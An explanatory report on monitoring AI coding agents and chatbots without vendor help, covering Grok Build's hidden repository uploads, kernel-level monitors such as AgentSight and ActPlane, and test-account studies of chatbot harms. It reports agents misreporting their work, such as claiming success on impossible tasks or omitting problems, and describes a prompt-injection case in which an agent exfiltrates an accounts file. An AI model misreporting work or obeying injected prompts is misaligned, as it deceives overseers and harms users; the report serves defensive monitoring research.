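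cereblab relied on canaries, which are unique markers planted in files so that their appearance elsewhere proves the data moved. The first went into a throwaway project with a file of fake credentials. When Grok Build read the files, its request to xAI's model contained the fake key and database password in plain text. It had also packed them into an archive for a separate storage address. cereblab accepted that a cloud-based agent has to send what its model reads, but objected that Grok Build had not masked the passwords and had sent a second copy to storage. The fake key did not look much like a real one, so a filter that recognised realistic keys might still have existed.

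In another run, cereblab told Grok Build to reply "OK" and read no files. A canary in an unread file did not appear in any request to the model. However, cereblab had not been able to unpack the storage uploads to look for the same canary, so the run did not show that the tool sent only what the model read.

The next test closed that gap. cereblab planted a canary in a real Git repository, a folder of files stored with the history of their changes, and again told Grok Build not to open anything. Grok Build sent 152,102 bytes to the storage address, and the server returned status code 200. The upload was a Git bundle, which packs a repository into a single file. cereblab unpacked the captured copy with Git's standard command and recovered 47 files, four recorded changes and the exact text of the canary. A plain text search of the captured bytes would probably have missed the canary, because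 Git compresses the files in a bundle. The same procedure on a second, unrelated repository recovered a different canary.

Elsewhere, cereblab says the first repository has 298 files, but the bundle contained only 47. The difference may be because Git packs only files that the user has told it to track, though cereblab doesn't say so. The captures therefore support the claim that Grok Build uploaded every tracked file better than the claim that it uploaded everything in the folder.

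To see whether the uploads grew with the project, cereblab made a repository containing about 12 GB of random data that the agent never read. Random data barely compresses, so the size of the upload should roughly follow the size of the files.

| Destination | Requests | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's model | 5 | 196,705 bytes (192 KB) |
| xAI's storage address | 83 | 5,476,228,005 bytes (5.10 GiB) |

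The model requests were far too small to contain the files, so something other than the model's reading must have caused the storage traffic. The timing also supports this. xAI's server began refusing model requests because the free account had reached its limit, but it accepted another 76 storage requests from Grok Build at or after that point.

The storage traffic was about 27,800 times the model traffic, and this ratio became the headline figure. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* put it at about 26,000 and described it as how much more data the tool sent than the task needed. The ratio depends mostly on the size of the test repository, though. With the same model traffic, a 100 MB upload would have produced a ratio of about 500. The 12 GB test shows that the upload mechanism worked on a large scale, but the evidence of what the uploads contained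 comes from the two small bundles.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) points out that the capture does not show the model disobeying an instruction, though many people understood the story that way. The upload travelled separately from the model's traffic, and the program around the model could have sent it without the model doing anything. Another researcher, Hari, reported a full upload in a session where the model made no tool calls, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Elon Musk's xAI is facing backlash*. An evaluator who tested only the model's replies would have seen it answer "OK" as instructed and missed the upload.

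### Turning off "Improve the model"

xAI's settings included a switch labelled "Improve the model", which controls whether the company may use a customer's data for training. With the switch off, Grok Build still uploaded the repository, and cereblab recovered the unread canary from it. xAI's server also went on sending Grok Build a setting named `trace_upload_enabled` with the value "true".

cereblab concludes that the switch makes no difference to the upload. This wasn't a perfectly controlled comparison, because the 12 GB test used the default setting while the test with the switch off used a different repository and an upgraded account. But one complete upload with the switch off is enough to show that turning it off did not reliably keep code on the user's machine. It may well have changed what xAI was permitted to do with the code afterwards.

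TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that xAI had marketed the tool with the claim "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". If xAI did make that claim, it was false, because even the tool's ordinary model requests sent content from the codebase to xAI's servers.

### Gaps and mistakes in the evidence

cereblab published a list of things the tests had not proved. They show that xAI's server received and accepted the files, but they can't show whether xAI trained a model on them. cereblab did not find the upload described in the installation script or the quick-start guide, but had not searched all of xAI's documentation. And since cereblab had tried only some kinds of account and some settings, it remained possible that another setting would have stopped the upload.

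It is also unclear whether Grok Build uploaded files outside Git's control. Someone who ran it in their home directory reported watching it upload SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), a password manager's database and family photos; Willison (2026) quotes part of the account in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. People don't usually keep such files in Git. cereblab did not test whether Grok Build also uploaded files that a user had told Git to ignore.

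cereblab watched uploads from repositories of 64 MB, about 600 MB, about 3 GB and 12 GB, but kept only the log of the 12 GB test. That log is incomplete because cereblab stopped recording after 5.10 GiB, while uploads were still running. During the 3 GB test, cereblab saw data going directly to Google's storage service, but then overwrote the log. The claim that the files were bound for Google Cloud now rests on names inside the program and a captured list of destinations, which are good evidence but less direct than a recording of the transfer.

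cereblab at first wrongly concluded that the large uploads had failed and that Grok Build had deleted the data locally, because nettop, a Mac tool that counts network traffic by program, showed less than 1 MB for the process cereblab was watching. But a separate process was doing the uploading, and some of its transfers went straight to Google's addresses, so a count for the main program or for xAI's server missed them. cereblab withdrew the conclusion after the proxy recorded the traffic.

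An earlier draft made the opposite mistake. Grok Build keeps files waiting for upload in a folder, and cereblab had treated the emptying of that folder as proof that the files had been uploaded. But the program also emptied the folder when it gave up on an upload. A monitor therefore has to cover every process and every destination to report "no upload", whereas one captured file is enough to prove that an upload happened.

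Other people's results make cereblab's account more credible. A commenter called wetlink, using an identical copy of the program on another Mac, found 339 entries for queued repository uploads in Grok Build's log, across four projects. In one session the tool had treated the user's whole home directory as the project. These entries show that the program prepared uploads, but they don't prove that each one arrived. In The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*, two users also said their logs seemed to show private repositories leaving their machines.

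wetlink made a mistake too, reporting that Grok Build ignored two privacy settings in its configuration file. The settings did work, but environment variables left over on the test machine had overridden them. wetlink posted a correction the same day. A test of a privacy control needs a clean machine, and it helps to publish the method so that others can find this kind of error.

### Other coding agents

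cereblab also compared Grok Build with three competitors. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini sent none while idle, but a usage limit stopped its test on a realistic task. The comparison makes Grok Build look unusual, although the evidence on Gemini is thin.

In October 2026 The Stochastic Parrot ran a similar test on newer versions of the same three tools. It planted canaries in four places, ran each tool three times, and searched the requests for the canaries and for the signature of a Git bundle. It found neither in any of the nine runs. The largest upload outside the model traffic was about 400 KB of usage statistics from Codex, with no file contents.

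The result is reassuring, but it covers one prompt on one machine with default settings. If a tool uploaded a repository in a random quarter of its sessions, three runs would all miss it 42% of the time. The Stochastic Parrot, a largely automated site, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the judge of its article, and Anthropic makes one of the three tools. That matters less for a text search than for a judgement about whether some behaviour was dangerous.

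A prompt that asks for nothing is a good way to find background uploads, but an agent that sends nothing unexpected in that test might still send too much during normal work. In *What data do coding agents send and where to*, the network security company Chaser Systems tested seven coding tools on more varied tasks. It asked the agents to commit and push code, upload a test report to a public website, and list the contents of a credentials file outside the project folder.

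### xAI's response

cereblab's analysis appeared on the weekend of 11 and 12 July. On 13 July cereblab ran the same version of Grok Build six more times and recorded no storage uploads at all. The program had not changed, but xAI's server was now sending it different settings. One of them, `disable_codebase_upload`, had the value "true", and `trace_upload_enabled` had gone from "true" to "false". A developer, Peter Dedene, reported that his account received the first of these settings as well.

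This is a server-side switch, also called a remote feature flag. The program contains code for some behaviour, and settings from the vendor's server determine whether that code runs. Vendors have ordinary reasons to use these switches, such as trying a feature on a few customers or turning off a faulty one quickly. Here the switch probably protected many users sooner than an update would have, but it left the upload code on their machines. The Hacker News reports that an analysis of the later version 0.2.99 still found the code, so xAI could have restarted the uploads without a software update.

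xAI's public statements directed people to a different control. The company, now part of SpaceX and also known as SpaceXAI, said it stored no code from business teams with a zero-data-retention arrangement. Everyone else could run a command called `/privacy` to stop it from keeping their data and to delete what it already held. cereblab tested the command and found that it did not block what Grok Build sent. In comments reported by CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), cereblab objected to xAI presenting it as the remedy, since the server-side switch had stopped the uploads for everyone whether or not they had opted out.

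Musk promised on 13 July that all uploaded user data would be "completely and utterly deleted". Outsiders cannot verify the deletion from network traffic, and TNW found that no independent audit had confirmed it. Users whose repositories contained passwords or keys had good reason to replace them whether or not xAI deleted the data. This included passwords and keys already removed from the current files, because the uploaded bundles also contained the repositories' history.

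Two days later xAI published Grok Build's source code under a licence that lets anyone inspect and reuse it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Musk committed to this after Sam Altman publicly called the uploads "concerning". Willison found remnants of the upload system in the code, including a function for session data that now always returned an error. The Stochastic Parrot later searched one version of the published code and found no mention of Git bundles. A text search can miss code that uses a different name, but the two results suggest that xAI had removed the code that uploaded whole repositories.

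xAI released the code as a single snapshot without its development history, so readers could not see when or why the company had added the uploads. Published code also does not prove that the program people download was built from it. Someone has to compare the two, or route the downloaded program's traffic through a proxy again.

xAI also said in its announcement that "when data upload was disabled, this choice was respected". That is hard to square with cereblab's test if the choice means "Improve the model", which is the switch most people would have tried. It may be true of another setting. wetlink found that `disable_codebase_upload`, placed in the user's own configuration file, did stop the repository uploads, even with other settings trying to force them on. Few users can have known that it existed.

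Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) reports that xAI expanded its security documentation on 28 July, adding sections on zero data retention, the privacy controls and a consent screen about keeping data. These additions improve its disclosure. xAI also says it turned off retention by default on 12 July, according to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*. However, when The Hacker News covered the retests, xAI had not explained why the tool had uploaded full repositories, how long it had kept them or how many people were affected. Musk's remark that keeping some data helps with debugging does not obviously explain why the tool would need a project's entire history.

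### Checking more than once

Someone who first tested Grok Build 0.2.93 on 14 July would have found no repository uploads and might have declared that version safe, although the same file was uploading repositories a few days earlier. A network recording is therefore evidence of how a program behaved with a particular account and server settings on a particular day, and the version number identifies only the program.

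wetlink published a script that repeats the canary test and recommended running it after every update. Updates are a sensible trigger, since they can change what a privacy setting does, but the events of 13 July show that they are not enough. A monitor also has to run on a schedule, or record traffic all the time.

How often the recording should run depends on how brief a change it is meant to catch. If a vendor turned uploads on for two days, a weekly check would have a two in seven chance of falling in that period, while a daily check would be almost certain to. If the vendor turned them on for only 1% of accounts, chosen at random, a single tester would probably see nothing, and 100 testers with separate accounts would have only a 63% chance that at least one was affected. With 300 testers, the chance would rise to about 95%. Monitoring by many ordinary users could therefore catch changes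 that one careful researcher would miss.

The settings are also worth recording on each run. Grok Build received them in readable form, so a monitor could have raised an alarm when `trace_upload_enabled` changed to "true", perhaps before any files left the machine. But a vendor can rename or encrypt such settings, so the canary test is still necessary. wetlink's script also reports a failure if it cannot observe what it was looking for. This is a good rule for any repeated check, because if a proxy stops receiving traffic, its empty log could be mistaken for evidence that the tool sent nothing.

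Server-side switches also make old findings harder to confirm. After 13 July, nobody could reproduce the uploads simply by installing the same version. cereblab had kept the captured bundles and published their digital fingerprints, so others can check that a copy has not changed since publication. The fingerprints cannot prove that the bundles came from Grok Build. For evidence of their origin, outsiders depend largely on people like wetlink, who had checked their own machines and kept the logs.

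## Watching processes, files and system calls

A network recording can show that a file left the computer, but not which files an agent deleted or whether it ran the tests it reported running. Most users learn about these things from the agent's own closing message.

### What an agent's report leaves out

Such messages can be wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites two studies of the problem. Guo and colleagues gave agents tasks that broken tools or missing files had made impossible, and found that agents would conceal the problem and report success. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 real coding sessions, and inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment they found, not 22.58% of all sessions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes that most of these misalignment episodes took up developers' effort and reduced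 their trust but did no damage.

Outright false claims of success may be fairly rare. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests of 14 agent configurations on small coding jobs that offered a shortcut. Each configuration had 12 runs, and most had none in which the agent took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. But when the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, OpenAI's Codex went along with it in all six replies without mentioning the contradiction.

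Omissions like this are harder to notice than false statements. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measures them by comparing what a reader could learn about a task from the agent's report with what they could learn from the execution record. Checking that the task succeeded doesn't verify the report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report on a successful task can still misdescribe what the agent saw or what a file contains.

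The operating system can be used to check what an agent says it did. An agent needs system calls to use the disk or the network card, because the processor lets only the kernel operate them directly. Suppose an agent reports that it ran the tests and they passed. If it ran them on the user's machine, the kernel started a test program, which ended with an exit code, a number that is normally zero for success. If no test program started while a working monitor was recording, the claim is false. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) calls such an operation "claimed but not performed", a state that ordinary operating systems never had to deal with.

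Monitoring system calls does not capture calculations inside the agent's own memory, but those change nothing outside the program. A bigger difficulty is that system calls reveal very little about the purpose of an action. A record may show that a program opened `config.json` and then connected to a server, which could be a routine update or a theft. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the agent was trying to do.

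### How AgentSight joins prompts to actions

AgentSight, the monitor from 2025 that passes its records to a second language model, is meant to supply that context. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel and attach them to particular events. The kernel checks each program before loading it, for example to make sure it will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't.

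One set of these probes attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt text in libraries such as OpenSSL. The probes copy each prompt just before encryption and each reply just after decryption, so the user does not need a proxy. Replies often arrive in fragments, which AgentSight reassembles.

The other set records actions, such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a server. A computer produces many of these events, most of them unrelated to the agent. AgentSight therefore tracks which process (running program) started which, and a filter in the kernel discards events from any process that does not descend from the agent.

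AgentSight then has to work out which reply led to which action, and it uses three clues:

- **Ancestry:** the action came from the agent or from a program that the agent started, directly or indirectly.
- **Timing:** the action followed a reply closely, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

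If a reply tells the agent to run `npm test`, and 200 milliseconds later a child of the agent starts `npm` with the argument `test`, all three clues agree and the link is hard to doubt. But when several agents work at once, an action may come 400 milliseconds after one reply and 200 milliseconds after another, so timing cannot show which reply caused it. Timing also fails if the agent waits ten seconds for the user to approve a command. Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues together "definitively establish" what caused what, but elsewhere they call the method heuristic linking, which seems more accurate.

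### What the evaluation measured

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. A year later, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, repeated the comparison on similar tasks with a newer version of Claude Code and five runs of each. They were presenting a rival tool, so they had no reason to favor AgentSight.

| Task | Original test, seconds without and with AgentSight | Slowdown | Later test, seconds without and with AgentSight | Slowdown |
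|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 → 132.33 | 3.4% | 167.14 → 174.70 | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 → 23.64 | 4.9% | 100.40 → 102.90 | 2.5% |
| Compiling code | 92.40 → 92.72 | 0.4% | 23.00 → 23.40 | 1.7% |

The average slowdown is 2.9% in both tests. The individual figures are less reliable because the number of steps an agent takes and the speed of the vendor's servers can vary between runs. That variation could easily explain a difference of 1.1 seconds on a 23-second task. Still, the two tests together make it fairly likely that AgentSight slows agents little enough to be left running.

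The evidence that AgentSight finds dangerous behaviour is much thinner. In the main security test, the researchers told an agent to download and build a small program. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt, read a system file that lists the computer's accounts and sent the file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, covering everything from the web page to the upload. The second model then output a high-confidence score for an attack, with the explanation that the agent's actions did not fit its task.

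In two other cases, agents wasted effort. In one, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same mistake in it. In the other, six coding agents blocked one another by trying to use the same files. AgentSight's record of their work contained 3,153 events even after merging.

These case studies show that AgentSight can work, but the researchers did not report how often it detects attacks or how often it raises an alarm when an agent builds a harmless project. A monitor that missed half of all attacks would still have an even chance of catching a single one. The second language model makes the final judgment, and it could reach a wrong conclusion even from a complete and accurate record.

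Some effects come too late for AgentSight to link them to a reply. An agent might write a file on Monday that an unrelated program reads on Tuesday. That program is not in the agent's family tree, and the read falls far outside the half-second window. AgentLoupe, a system by Bao and colleagues, handles this by labeling each exchange with the model in the kernel. The label passes to the programs the agent starts and the files it writes, and later to any program that opens those files. In their two case studies, AgentLoupe traced a delayed action back to the exchange that caused it.

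The labels made the same three tasks 4.5% to 8% slower. They can also spread to so many files and programs that having one means little. Bao and colleagues limit this by starting a new label for each independent prompt, but they have not measured how often labels spread wrongly or fail to spread.

*Agent-Warden* describes a simpler version that never reads the prompts. It marks the agent's processes, the files they write and any process that reads those files. This slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. A user can trace a suspicious file to the agent, but not to the instruction that led to it.

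### How much system calls help detection

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports detection measurements, which AgentSight's case studies lack, although it tested other detectors. The researchers, from the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services, recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code with 17 kinds of attack. They ran each session in its own container, so every recorded event belonged to a known session. Sessions averaged about 3,500 events.

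For each session they kept the system calls and the "application view", which is the user's prompt, the agent's transcript and the descriptions of its tools. They then trained or prompted ten detectors, each using one or both kinds of evidence. They rated each detector by the chance that it would score a randomly chosen malicious session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give a result of 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

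A standard statistical detector scored 0.750 from system calls alone on types of attack it had not seen in training. Adding the application view raised this to 0.850. Across all ten detectors, each kind of evidence caught attacks that the other tended to miss:

| Attack | Application view | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying secrets into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Planting false references in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
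| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

These results come from an easier test, in which the detectors had already seen examples of each attack. They support AgentSight's idea of recording both what the model wrote and what the computer did. An attack that copies secrets may leave nothing in the transcript, while one that only changes what the agent tells the user may involve only ordinary system calls.

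The study also suggests caution about ready-made rules, since Falco, a widely used open-source monitor for Linux servers, scored only 0.572 with its default rules. Harmless coding agents also start programs, search folders and contact outside servers, and a rule written for a web server may flag all of that as suspicious. Typical harmless and malicious sessions looked much alike, and the differences appeared mainly in sessions with unusually high counts.

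The scores probably overstate the detectors' performance somewhat. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the captured evidence contained a predefined sign that the attack had taken effect. They counted most other sessions with planted attacks as harmless and left out a few ambiguous ones. The study therefore cannot show how often an attack would leave no sign in either kind of evidence. The scores also don't measure how many alarms would be false, because that depends on the threshold for raising an alarm.

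### Keeping up with new versions

A vendor can make a monitor stop working without meaning to. Early versions of Claude Code ran on Node.js and used a separate encryption library, where AgentSight's standard probes could find the functions they needed by name. By February 2026, Claude Code had become a single 213 MB program with the encryption code built in and the function names removed. When AgentSight's developers tried their standard probe on this version, it captured nothing. Developers usually package programs this way for reasons such as easier installation, not to block monitoring.

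eunomia's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* describes the repair. Claude Code now used Bun, an open-source alternative to Node.js, and Bun's makers publish a build with the function names left in. The developers used it to work out where the same functions were in Claude Code, then taught their probe to search for them automatically. They did this with the help of Claude Code itself. Anthropic did not have to cooperate, but it could have made the job slower by refusing such requests.

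The repaired probe captured 92 lines of traffic in a minute, including usage statistics, but no conversation with the model. Nobody had sent the model a new message during the recording. The probe's makers at first concluded that Claude Code must encrypt its conversations by a second route, and they spent some time investigating this route, which did not exist. A canary prompt with a known phrase would have shown much sooner whether the probe could capture conversations.

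The probes on system calls do not depend on how a program encrypts its traffic. When the encryption probes fail, a monitor can still record that the agent deleted a folder, but it can no longer connect the deletion to a prompt. Agent-Warden never reads prompts, so it has no encryption probes to maintain.

The analysis can need upkeep too. One of King and colleagues' detectors did well on Claude Code but scored only 0.662 on sessions from a different agent. They traced most of the drop to a count of files in the computer's temporary folder, where Claude Code always writes some files and the other agent often wrote none.

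According to its documentation, AgentSight version 1.0.29, from August 2026, now supports Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Kimi Code and Grok Build without any special settings. Its probes still cannot monitor Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, because Cursor's encryption code is hard to find and its messages use a format that AgentSight cannot interpret. AgentSight instead reads the session files that Cursor saves on the user's disk.

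AgentSight has also come to depend more on records of this kind. In July, Zheng and colleagues still listed a Linux kernel with eBPF as a requirement. By August, some commands also worked on Windows and macOS, but only by reading the agents' own session files. Those files help show where an agent spent its time, but they are much weaker as a safety check. According to AgentSight's documentation, logs under an agent's control can be "incomplete, disabled, or modified".

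### AEGIS

AEGIS, by the developer antropos17 and a few contributors, is for people who want a dashboard without much setup. It works mainly on Windows, with experimental support for macOS and Linux. The project's March 2026 description on Ecosyste.ms presents it as the AI-agent equivalent of the security software that companies install on staff computers.

AEGIS recognises agents by comparing running programs with a list of 107 signatures. It watches folders that hold passwords, login keys and cloud credentials, and 27 folders where agents keep their settings. It logs each agent's network connections and labels their destinations as known or unknown services. It also compares the current session with the agent's last ten and combines the results into a risk score, with grades from A+ to F. None of this requires the optional threat assessment by Anthropic.

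The ten-session comparison can catch an agent whose behaviour suddenly changes, such as one that normally contacts two servers and now contacts twenty. It is less useful against behaviour present from the start. Grok Build routinely uploaded repositories before xAI switched the uploads off, so ten sessions recorded in that period would have made the uploads look normal.

AEGIS also cannot yet identify which process accessed a file, a feature its developers list as future work. If a login key changes while Claude Code, a backup program and the user's text editor are all running, AEGIS can report the change but cannot prove that Claude Code made it. File events may still raise an agent's risk score in AEGIS, so a bad grade is a reason to investigate but does not prove misbehaviour. AgentSight and Agent-Warden avoid this problem on Linux by recording the process along with the event.

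The March version, 0.10.0-alpha, was an early release that the developers recommended only for development and testing. It could not block anything, so they advised also using a sandbox, which restricts what an agent can reach. They reported that the software passed 707 automated tests. Such tests check that the code works as intended, but they provide little evidence of how many dangerous actions it would catch or how many harmless ones it would flag. The description contains no figures for either.

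### Enforcing rules in the kernel

Some monitors can stop an action as well as record it. ActPlane, which shares several developers with AgentSight, lets an agent or a user write rules that the Linux kernel enforces. A rule might forbid deleting anything in a data folder, or stop the agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. To apply rules about sequences of events, ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network connections, much as AgentLoupe does. For example, one rule can label any program that reads a file of passwords, and another can stop programs with that label from connecting to the internet.

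Only some of the instructions given to an agent can become rules that the kernel enforces. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. They found 1,361 statements telling an agent what to do or not do, and judged that the kernel could enforce 607 of them (45%). Most of the rest concerned the contents of files or the style of the agent's work.

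They then tested 38 of these rules on 190 recorded tasks, of which 114 broke a rule and 76 obeyed it. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three systems that check only the agent's tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. All the systems did about equally well when the agent broke a rule openly in a tool call. ActPlane's advantage came from violations that happened inside another program. These left no clear sign in the tool call but still had to pass through the kernel.

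ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 tasks that obeyed the rules (24%), almost always because a rule was too broad. The three other systems each made 24 to 28 such errors. The researchers had chosen harmless tasks that resembled violations, so the rate in everyday use would presumably be lower. When they let a model revise the rules after seeing the missed violations, detection rose to 94.7%. But they measured this on the same recordings, and the revised rules might do less well on new ones.

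In a second experiment, agents worked on 361 office and personal tasks that invited them to do something unsafe, such as leaking passwords. Without ActPlane, they did so in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agents had handled safely without it. Many users would probably find that annoying enough to loosen the rules. The slowdown was small, at 1.9% when replaying an agent's actions with 32 rules and at most 8.4% for a much heavier job with 100 rules.

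The kernel part of ActPlane doesn't need the vendor's cooperation, but two other parts rely on vendors. In these experiments, models from OpenAI and Anthropic turned the written instructions into rules. An open-weight model or a careful person could do that instead, though less well or more slowly. When ActPlane stops an action, it sends the agent an explanation through hooks, which are points where the vendor's software lets other programs add messages. Agents corrected themselves after 97.7% of detected violations when they received explanations, compared with 31.4% when they didn't. If the vendor removed the hooks, ActPlane could still block actions, but the agent would be much less likely to correct itself.

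*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) has since tested ActPlane independently, running 15 fixed actions and using a separate kernel sensor to confirm what had happened. ActPlane checked seven of the actions, and the other eight went unchecked. This does not contradict the 77.2%, which is a share of rule violations in a different set of tasks, but it does show that running in the kernel does not ensure that a monitor checks every action. A kernel monitor can in principle observe almost everything an agent does outside the agent's own memory, but in practice it observes only the events for which its developers have written probes.

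Toyoda and colleagues could also load ActPlane on only one of the three Linux kernels they tried. A user who updates Linux might therefore lose the monitor even if the agent has not changed. Small volunteer projects may struggle to keep their monitors working as both a large vendor's agent and Linux change.

### Privileges and remote machines

This kind of monitor needs higher privileges than the agent; otherwise, a faulty or hostile agent could interfere with it. AgentSight's probes need root, the account with full control of a Linux machine, while the agent continues to run as an ordinary user. An employee without administrator rights on a company laptop could not install the probes. A user who runs the agent as root, perhaps to avoid permission errors, removes the separation that makes the record trustworthy.

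AgentSight's database of prompts, replies, file paths and network destinations needs the same protection as a proxy's log.

Local probes also record little of what happens on other computers. If an agent on a laptop asks an online service to delete a customer's record, the laptop's kernel handles an encrypted connection, and the deletion happens on the service's machine. Encryption probes may capture the request, but not what the service did with it. Several of the unsafe actions that ActPlane failed to stop were changes inside this kind of service.

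When the whole agent runs in the vendor's cloud, as when commands run in containers that OpenAI hosts, the user cannot attach a probe to the kernel. The user can still run the tests on any code the agent returns, but that checks only the result.

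## Testing a remote AI service without the vendor's help

A monitor that cannot watch a vendor's servers can still test the service by sending it prompts through an ordinary account. Researchers use such tests to study how chatbots respond to vulnerable users. The tests can also show whether a service has changed since an earlier test, or whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises.

### Accounts posing as teenagers

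In a test-account study, researchers invent a user, open an account for them, send prewritten prompts and sort the replies into categories. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, did this with ChatGPT for its 2025 report *Fake Friend*.

CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes a study of ChatGPT that used three invented 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed and had thoughts of suicide, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers needed no help from OpenAI to open the accounts because, according to PBS, a new user only had to enter a birthdate showing they were at least 13. Each teenager had 20 prompts, and the conversations lasted up to two hours. The researchers then sent all 60 prompts another 20 times through OpenAI's developer API and collected 1,200 replies.

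CCDH judged 53% of those replies harmful. Education Week (2025) puts the number of harmful replies at 638 and reports that 47% of them led to a follow-up message encouraging more harmful behaviour. According to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT’s alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*, Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT often gave standard warnings but also detailed, personal guidance on drug use, restrictive dieting and self-harm. OpenAI replied on 5 August 2025 that it was still working on how the chatbot identifies such situations.

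The 1,200 replies came through the API, not the teenagers' accounts. The ChatGPT app can add its own instructions and filters, so a real 13-year-old might see a higher or lower rate of harmful replies.

Repeating 60 prompts also yields less information than asking 1,200 different questions. If the replies were independent, the margin of error on the 53% would be about 3 percentage points either way. If ChatGPT always gave the same kind of answer to a given prompt, CCDH would in effect have only 60 observations, and the margin would be about 13 points. The true margin is probably in between. Repetition is still useful because it shows whether a dangerous answer was a fluke.

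In 2026 CCDH and CNN published a broader test, *Killer Apps*. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks and political assassinations. According to Gizmodo, the researchers tried each scenario on each chatbot twice from US accounts and twice from EU accounts, for a total of 720 replies.

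Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their replies. Perplexity helped in 100% of its replies and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76%. With about 72 replies per chatbot, a result near 50% has a margin of error of at least 11 points. The gap between Perplexity and Claude is far larger than that, but the order of the chatbots in the middle may be due to chance.

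Snapchat's My AI, which Gizmodo calls a ChatGPT wrapper (a product built on OpenAI's model), was one of the two chatbots that mostly refused. ChatGPT itself was among the eight that mostly helped. If Gizmodo's description is right, the instructions and filters around a model can matter as much as the model, and a test of one product is weak evidence about another that uses the same model.

Engadget reports that Meta said it had made a fix after the study, while Google and OpenAI said they had released new models since the test. These may be real improvements, but outsiders can't tell without rerunning the test.

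### Deciding which replies are harmful

The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers classify the replies. If a reply urges a teenager to see a doctor and then provides a dangerous diet plan, one rater might call it harmful because of the plan, while another might rate it less harshly because it recommended seeing a doctor.

A good check is to have two people label the same replies separately and measure how often they agree, correcting for chance. If each labels 53% of replies harmful at random, they will agree about half the time, so 75% agreement is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, would be about 0.5 in this case.

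Narrower categories are easier to agree on. A Psychiatric Services study, which 404 Media reported on in August 2025, found that ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions about suicide 78% of the time. The chatbots in the study also hesitated to answer people seeking therapeutic help. A monitor that counted every refusal as safe would have scored that hesitation as a success.

Coders can also record what a chatbot did separately from how dangerous it was. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, does this for conversations about extremist ideas. It sorts replies by type, rates their risk, and tracks whether the risk rises or falls as a conversation continues. Tracking matters because a chatbot that handles a single question well may still give a dangerous reply to the tenth.

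### Conversations donated by users

Test accounts can show how a chatbot answers certain questions, but not how often real people ask them. A 53% failure rate on prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs therefore does not measure how much of what teenagers read on ChatGPT is harmful. To estimate that share, researchers need real conversations, which users can donate without the vendor's help.

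The best-known collection is WildChat, which holds about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. WildChat offered people free use of the chatbot in return for permission to collect their conversations. People who accept such an offer probably differ from ordinary customers. They may be more technical or less worried about privacy, and few are likely to discuss anything they wouldn't want a stranger to read.

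This bias can be large. Suppose 1 in 100 conversations contains a dangerous reply. If people donate 20% of those conversations because they are upset or angry, but only 2% of the rest, about 9% of the donated conversations will contain a dangerous reply. If they are ashamed of the dangerous ones and donate only 0.5% of them, the share falls to about 0.25%. The first estimate is about nine times the true rate and the second is about a quarter of it, and researchers cannot tell from the donated conversations alone whether their estimate is too high or too low.

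Researchers can reduce selection bias in donated conversations by recruiting people first and asking for everything they write to the service over the next month, so that donors do not pick out the conversations that upset them. Some people will still refuse to join, or will write differently because they know someone will read it. Matching the donors to the population by age and sex does not remove the bias if willingness to donate depends on what the conversations contain.

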